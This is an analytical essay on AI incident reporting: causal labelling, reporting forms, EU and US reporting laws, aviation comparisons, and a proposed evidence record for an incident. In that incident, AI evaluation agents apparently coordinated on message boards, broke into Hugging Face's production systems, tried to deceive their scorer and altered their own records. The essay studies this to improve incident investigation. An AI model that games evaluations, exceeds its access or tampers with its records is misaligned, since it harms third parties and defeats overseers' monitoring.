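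The two markings improve on a bare list of causes, and they show how much of the list is inference. The first 41 incidents received about 304 labels, and 51% of these were only "potential". That figure includes the labels for goals, which are nearly always obvious from the news. If all the goal labels were "known", then only about 39% of the other labels were "known".

Annotators choose the uncertain labels by combining expert knowledge with the methods and failure causes that other people assigned to earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. This is a sensible way to guess, but its weakness is that each guess influences later ones. Suppose annotators wrongly blame unrepresentative training data for the first three failures of translation systems. The next annotator may choose the same label because it seems typical, and anyone who counts the labels will find four cases of a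 cause that nobody has established. A record should therefore show whether each cause was inferred from the incident's own evidence or borrowed from similar cases.

Reporting forms ask about causes more directly. Sidhu and colleagues compare three:

- The European Commission's draft form asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive answer to a final report.
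- The OECD's framework of 29 criteria asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. It offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and lets reporters describe failures in the data, model or wider system.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposes a form for both incidents and near misses. It asks for technical documents such as model cards (developers' descriptions of their models), as well as the context and details of the harm.

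Reporters may answer an open question about causes with something as vague as "software error", while a checklist steers them towards the causes already on it. For the Tempe crash, a reporter could correctly tick both "overreliance" and "human error" yet leave out Uber's decision to put one person in each car instead of two. Both formats also collect mainly conclusions, but a later analyst needs to know which other explanations the reporter rejected and why.

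### A "but for" test based on news stories

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used news reports to judge what caused workplace AI incidents. They asked workers which traits an AI system should have for a given task, for example whether it should be practical or imaginative. A language model then read the reports to assess whether the AI had the opposite trait, and whether the incident would still have occurred if the AI had had the trait workers preferred. The researchers counted the mismatch as a cause if the AI had the opposite trait and the preferred one would have prevented the incident. By this test, mismatches caused 179 of 214 incidents, or 84%.

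The researchers acknowledge that this approach cannot establish causation as a controlled experiment could, and that other factors may have contributed. Another reason to doubt the figure is that a preferred trait can come close to meaning "does not make the mistake". The most common mismatch, in 59% of the affected tasks, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". If a legal assistant invents a court case, the claim that a precise one would not have done so is almost true by definition.

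The study also had many opportunities to find a mismatch. It used 12 pairs of traits, and a single mismatch in any task was enough to count the whole incident, so an incident with two tasks had 24 chances to be counted. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false mismatch, about 71% of such incidents would have at least one. Two researchers who checked a sample of 100 incidents mostly agreed with the model's answers, so its error rate may well have been lower. But their agreement shows only that the researchers and the model reached similar answers from the same news stories.

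The study also doesn't compare its incidents with uses of workplace AI that caused no trouble, where mismatches may be just as common. It is a good source of hypotheses about design, but we can't use it to estimate how many incidents a better design would prevent.

### What the law requires companies to report

Companies have much of the evidence that news stories lack, and new laws require them to report some of it.

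| Rule | In force | Near misses | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not covered | National authorities, which notify the Commission; for some providers, the EU's AI Office |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, with an optional code | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Only as background to a serious incident | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
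| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Only some cases of deception by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California | New York State |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which helps preserve evidence.

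The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 uses a "but for" test of cause, which has a familiar weakness with duplicate causes. If two companies' agents had each done enough to cause a loss, both companies could deny responsibility, because the loss would have happened even without their own agent. The phrase "reasonable likelihood" doesn't solve this, because it concerns the strength of the evidence and the problem is in the definition of a cause.

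Article 73's reporting duty was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but it is slightly unclear whether that date still stands. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list of new dates in the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not mention Article 73, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for the reporting duty as well. That seems right in practice, since a company can hardly report incidents involving high-risk systems before the rules that identify those systems apply.

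Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. They can meet it by following a code of practice or, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, in some other appropriate way. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most useful of these texts for causal analysis. It calls for the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis. The analysis must cover the model's relevant outputs, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that the model or a user bypassed.

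The code sensibly gives developers time to find the root cause. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm (five for a serious cybersecurity breach). Developers then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. Anthropic's hasty July explanation, which it later withdrew, shows why this extra time matters. However, the code has no procedure for correcting a final report that turns out to be wrong.

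Developers must keep the information they gather for at least five years. This is a great improvement on deleting logs after 30 days, but the information need not include every transcript or a working copy of the model. The code defines a near miss but requires data on near misses only where they may be connected to a serious incident, so a developer whose sandbox fails repeatedly without harm would have nothing to report under this commitment.

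The Hugging Face intrusion might not have been reportable in California, even though OpenAI has its headquarters there. Three of SB 53's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scorer, and some altered their own records, but the company could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

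If an incident qualifies in California, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of New York's law adopts California's definition. An earlier draft used thresholds such as a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

None of these laws creates a public collection of full reports. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. Such a summary may show that a type of incident has become more common, but no one could use it to test an explanation of a particular incident.

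Researchers who want more from incident databases have to decide what a reporting system is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal first among seven dimensions of system design, and it counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. A system meant to find causes needs to include these near misses because they help show which barriers prevented harm, though a system meant only to enforce rules can perhaps leave them out.

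### Aviation's separate systems

Aviation divides this work between institutions. In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents and publishes its findings, often with the interviews and technical records behind them. The board can't fine anyone, and US law bars claimants from using its reports in suits for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators gathered. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise to investigations, but the board excludes people who represent claimants or insurers.

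In NASA's confidential scheme, by contrast, analysts may telephone a pilot to clarify a report before they make it anonymous, but later researchers can't ask the pilot what happened next or match the report with the aircraft's records. The scheme therefore produces many leads but few cases that anyone could trace in full.

Many airlines also analyse recorded data from ordinary flights. If investigators find that a crew approached the runway too fast before a crash, an airline can check how often equally fast approaches ended in a normal landing. AI laboratories have large archives that could support the same kind of comparison, but they have no shared scheme for using them. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses.

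The EU has given one body the power both to collect incident reports and to punish the companies that file them, functions that US aviation separated. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, the AI Office will receive serious incident reports from the providers under its exclusive supervision, including companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. Under the same amendments, the office can also fine these providers. This is defensible for mandatory reports of serious harm, since someone has to enforce the law. But AI companies would probably be as reluctant as pilots were to volunteer near misses to a body that could punish them. A separate body with no power to fine would be better placed to collect those reports.

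### A fuller record of the Hugging Face incident

Entry 1604 in the AI Incident Database is carefully documented for a public index. In late November 2026, it had 12 reports, six dated notes by its editor and a link to earlier versions. It describes the companies' roles as "alleged" and identifies the incident date, July 11, as the editor's inference from Hugging Face's account.

The entry is much less useful to someone studying causes. The editor's notes begin in early July, so they leave out the agents' first message board in May and the advice on June 27 to let a run continue. The list of implicated AI systems includes Hugging Face's own infrastructure, which was the target. The 12 reports do not include the METR and Redwood investigation, although it has the best public evidence about the agents' motives. The summary includes the allegation that the models accessed test solutions, but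 not the dispute over whether that was their aim.

An analyst's version could keep the existing page as a summary and attach a file to it. The file would begin with a sequence of steps, each with its source and its weaknesses. A few rows might look like this.

| Date (2026) | Step | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent posts a note asking other agents for a file | OpenAI | No independent check published |
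| June 27 | Staff advise that a run using the message board need not stop | OpenAI | Probably true, since it embarrasses the company; reasons unknown |
| July 7 | Evaluations resume after the server is rebuilt | OpenAI | Approver unknown |
| July 11, 16:07 UTC | First known agent commands on Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI | Precise time; should be checked against Hugging Face's logs |
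| July 12, about 01:30 UTC | Many agents stop at the same moment | METR and Redwood investigators | Estimated time; cause unknown |

Every date should carry a label such as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The record should also define what counts as the end of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's form has a field for the end date but doesn't specify whether this is when someone fixed the system or when the harm stopped. The Hugging Face intrusion ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week later.

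The second part would list the causal claims and the evidence for and against each. It should rate claims about who acted separately from claims about why, and it should also cover decisions by staff. One of the 12 reports in entry 1604, a New York Times article, says that two employees raised security concerns with OpenAI's top executives months before the incident and that the executives ignored them.

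| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion | Both companies' records contain the same credentials, server and storage account | The companies had been in touch before comparing findings | Very high |
| The agents mainly wanted the test's solutions | They searched for and downloaded benchmark files | They had a method for producing correct answers without solutions | Low |
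| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | An AI model put about 60% of 100 sampled agents in this group | Nobody checked the classifications in detail | Moderate |
| Most agents joined because others had found a way in | Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a route | The attack had also become easier for agents with their own reasons | Low to moderate |
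| Training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles | OpenAI's review of its training found this | Outsiders have not seen the training records | Moderate |
| Acting on earlier warnings would have prevented the intrusion | Staff saw related behaviour in May and June | Agents might have escaped again by another route | Low to moderate |

These ratings are judgements, and another analyst might change several of them. The table lets readers see which ratings they disagree with and argue about the reasons. Each piece of evidence should have its own number and a note of the logs it is based on, so that three reports based on the same logs count only once. If a claim depends on not finding something, the record should also describe who searched and how.

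The next part of the record would be an inventory of the surviving evidence. For entry 1604, this would list the exact model versions, settings and tools, who has the transcripts and how long they will keep them, and whether anyone can still run the main model, which OpenAI deactivated. The entry currently lists an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model". Investigators should also store a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if someone edits it. The hashes would reveal later tampering, but not the changes that agents had already made to some transcripts.

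This inventory is hard to assemble after an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the warning signs are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. The Commission therefore wants providers to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong.

The inventory should also include uneventful runs. About 500 of the agents that used the largest message board did not join the attack. Many of them probably had no chance to join because they finished before it began. The most useful comparison is with agents that were still running after the route into Hugging Face became known but did not join. Investigators could match these with attackers that had similar tasks and a similar budget left.

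An incident database could keep only a sample of uneventful runs. In case-control studies, comparing each failure with m uneventful cases gives roughly m ÷ (m + 1) of the precision that an unlimited number would give, at least when the suspected cause has little effect. Four uneventful runs per failure therefore give about 80% of that precision. For the 10 runs in which AISI's agents went out of bounds, that would mean storing 40 other runs instead of all 112.

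The last part of the file would be a history of the explanations. It would start with Hugging Face's mistaken guesses on July 16 about who was behind the attack, then record OpenAI's public statement on July 21 that its own models were behind it, the dispute over motives, and OpenAI's follow-up report of November 10. The AI Incident Database already lets readers see earlier versions of an entry, but an ordinary edit history doesn't show which conclusions relied on a claim that someone has since withdrawn. If each lesson in the file cites its numbered evidence, an editor can find the lessons that need review.

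### What fuller records would cost

A file like this would contain sensitive material. According to entry 1604, agents tried to reach Hugging Face's private Slack messages and accessed customer datasets. Publishing the raw transcripts could expose the same people again. Removing names may not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal information from data treated this way.

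Transcripts of successful break-ins may also teach others how to repeat them. A subtler risk for research is that future models may train on published transcripts and learn to recognise tests built from them. Aviation has partly solved a similar problem by allowing the NTSB to publish the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the audio recording. An AI database could likewise publish what each piece of evidence shows and who has checked it, but let only vetted investigators read the original. Outsiders would have to trust those investigators, so at least some should be independent of the company.

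Companies will also worry about lawsuits. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. A row headed "acting on earlier warnings would have prevented the intrusion" would interest a claimant's lawyer, even if rated "low to moderate". Without protection, companies have good reason to describe root causes as vaguely as the rules allow. A rule like the NTSB's would help, as long as victims could still use the underlying facts.

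The other large drawback is the work involved. METR has said that a full investigation of an incident can take weeks or months, so nobody is going to produce a file like this for each of more than a thousand incidents. For most of them, the evidence no longer exists. Sidhu and colleagues add that wider reporting burdens the authorities, particularly if officials have to read each report.

The code of practice matches the level of detail to the severity of the incident. That is reasonable for a regulator, but it would give analysts good records of only the worst cases. A database could correct for this with little extra work by also documenting a few randomly chosen minor incidents and near misses each year as thoroughly as the serious ones.
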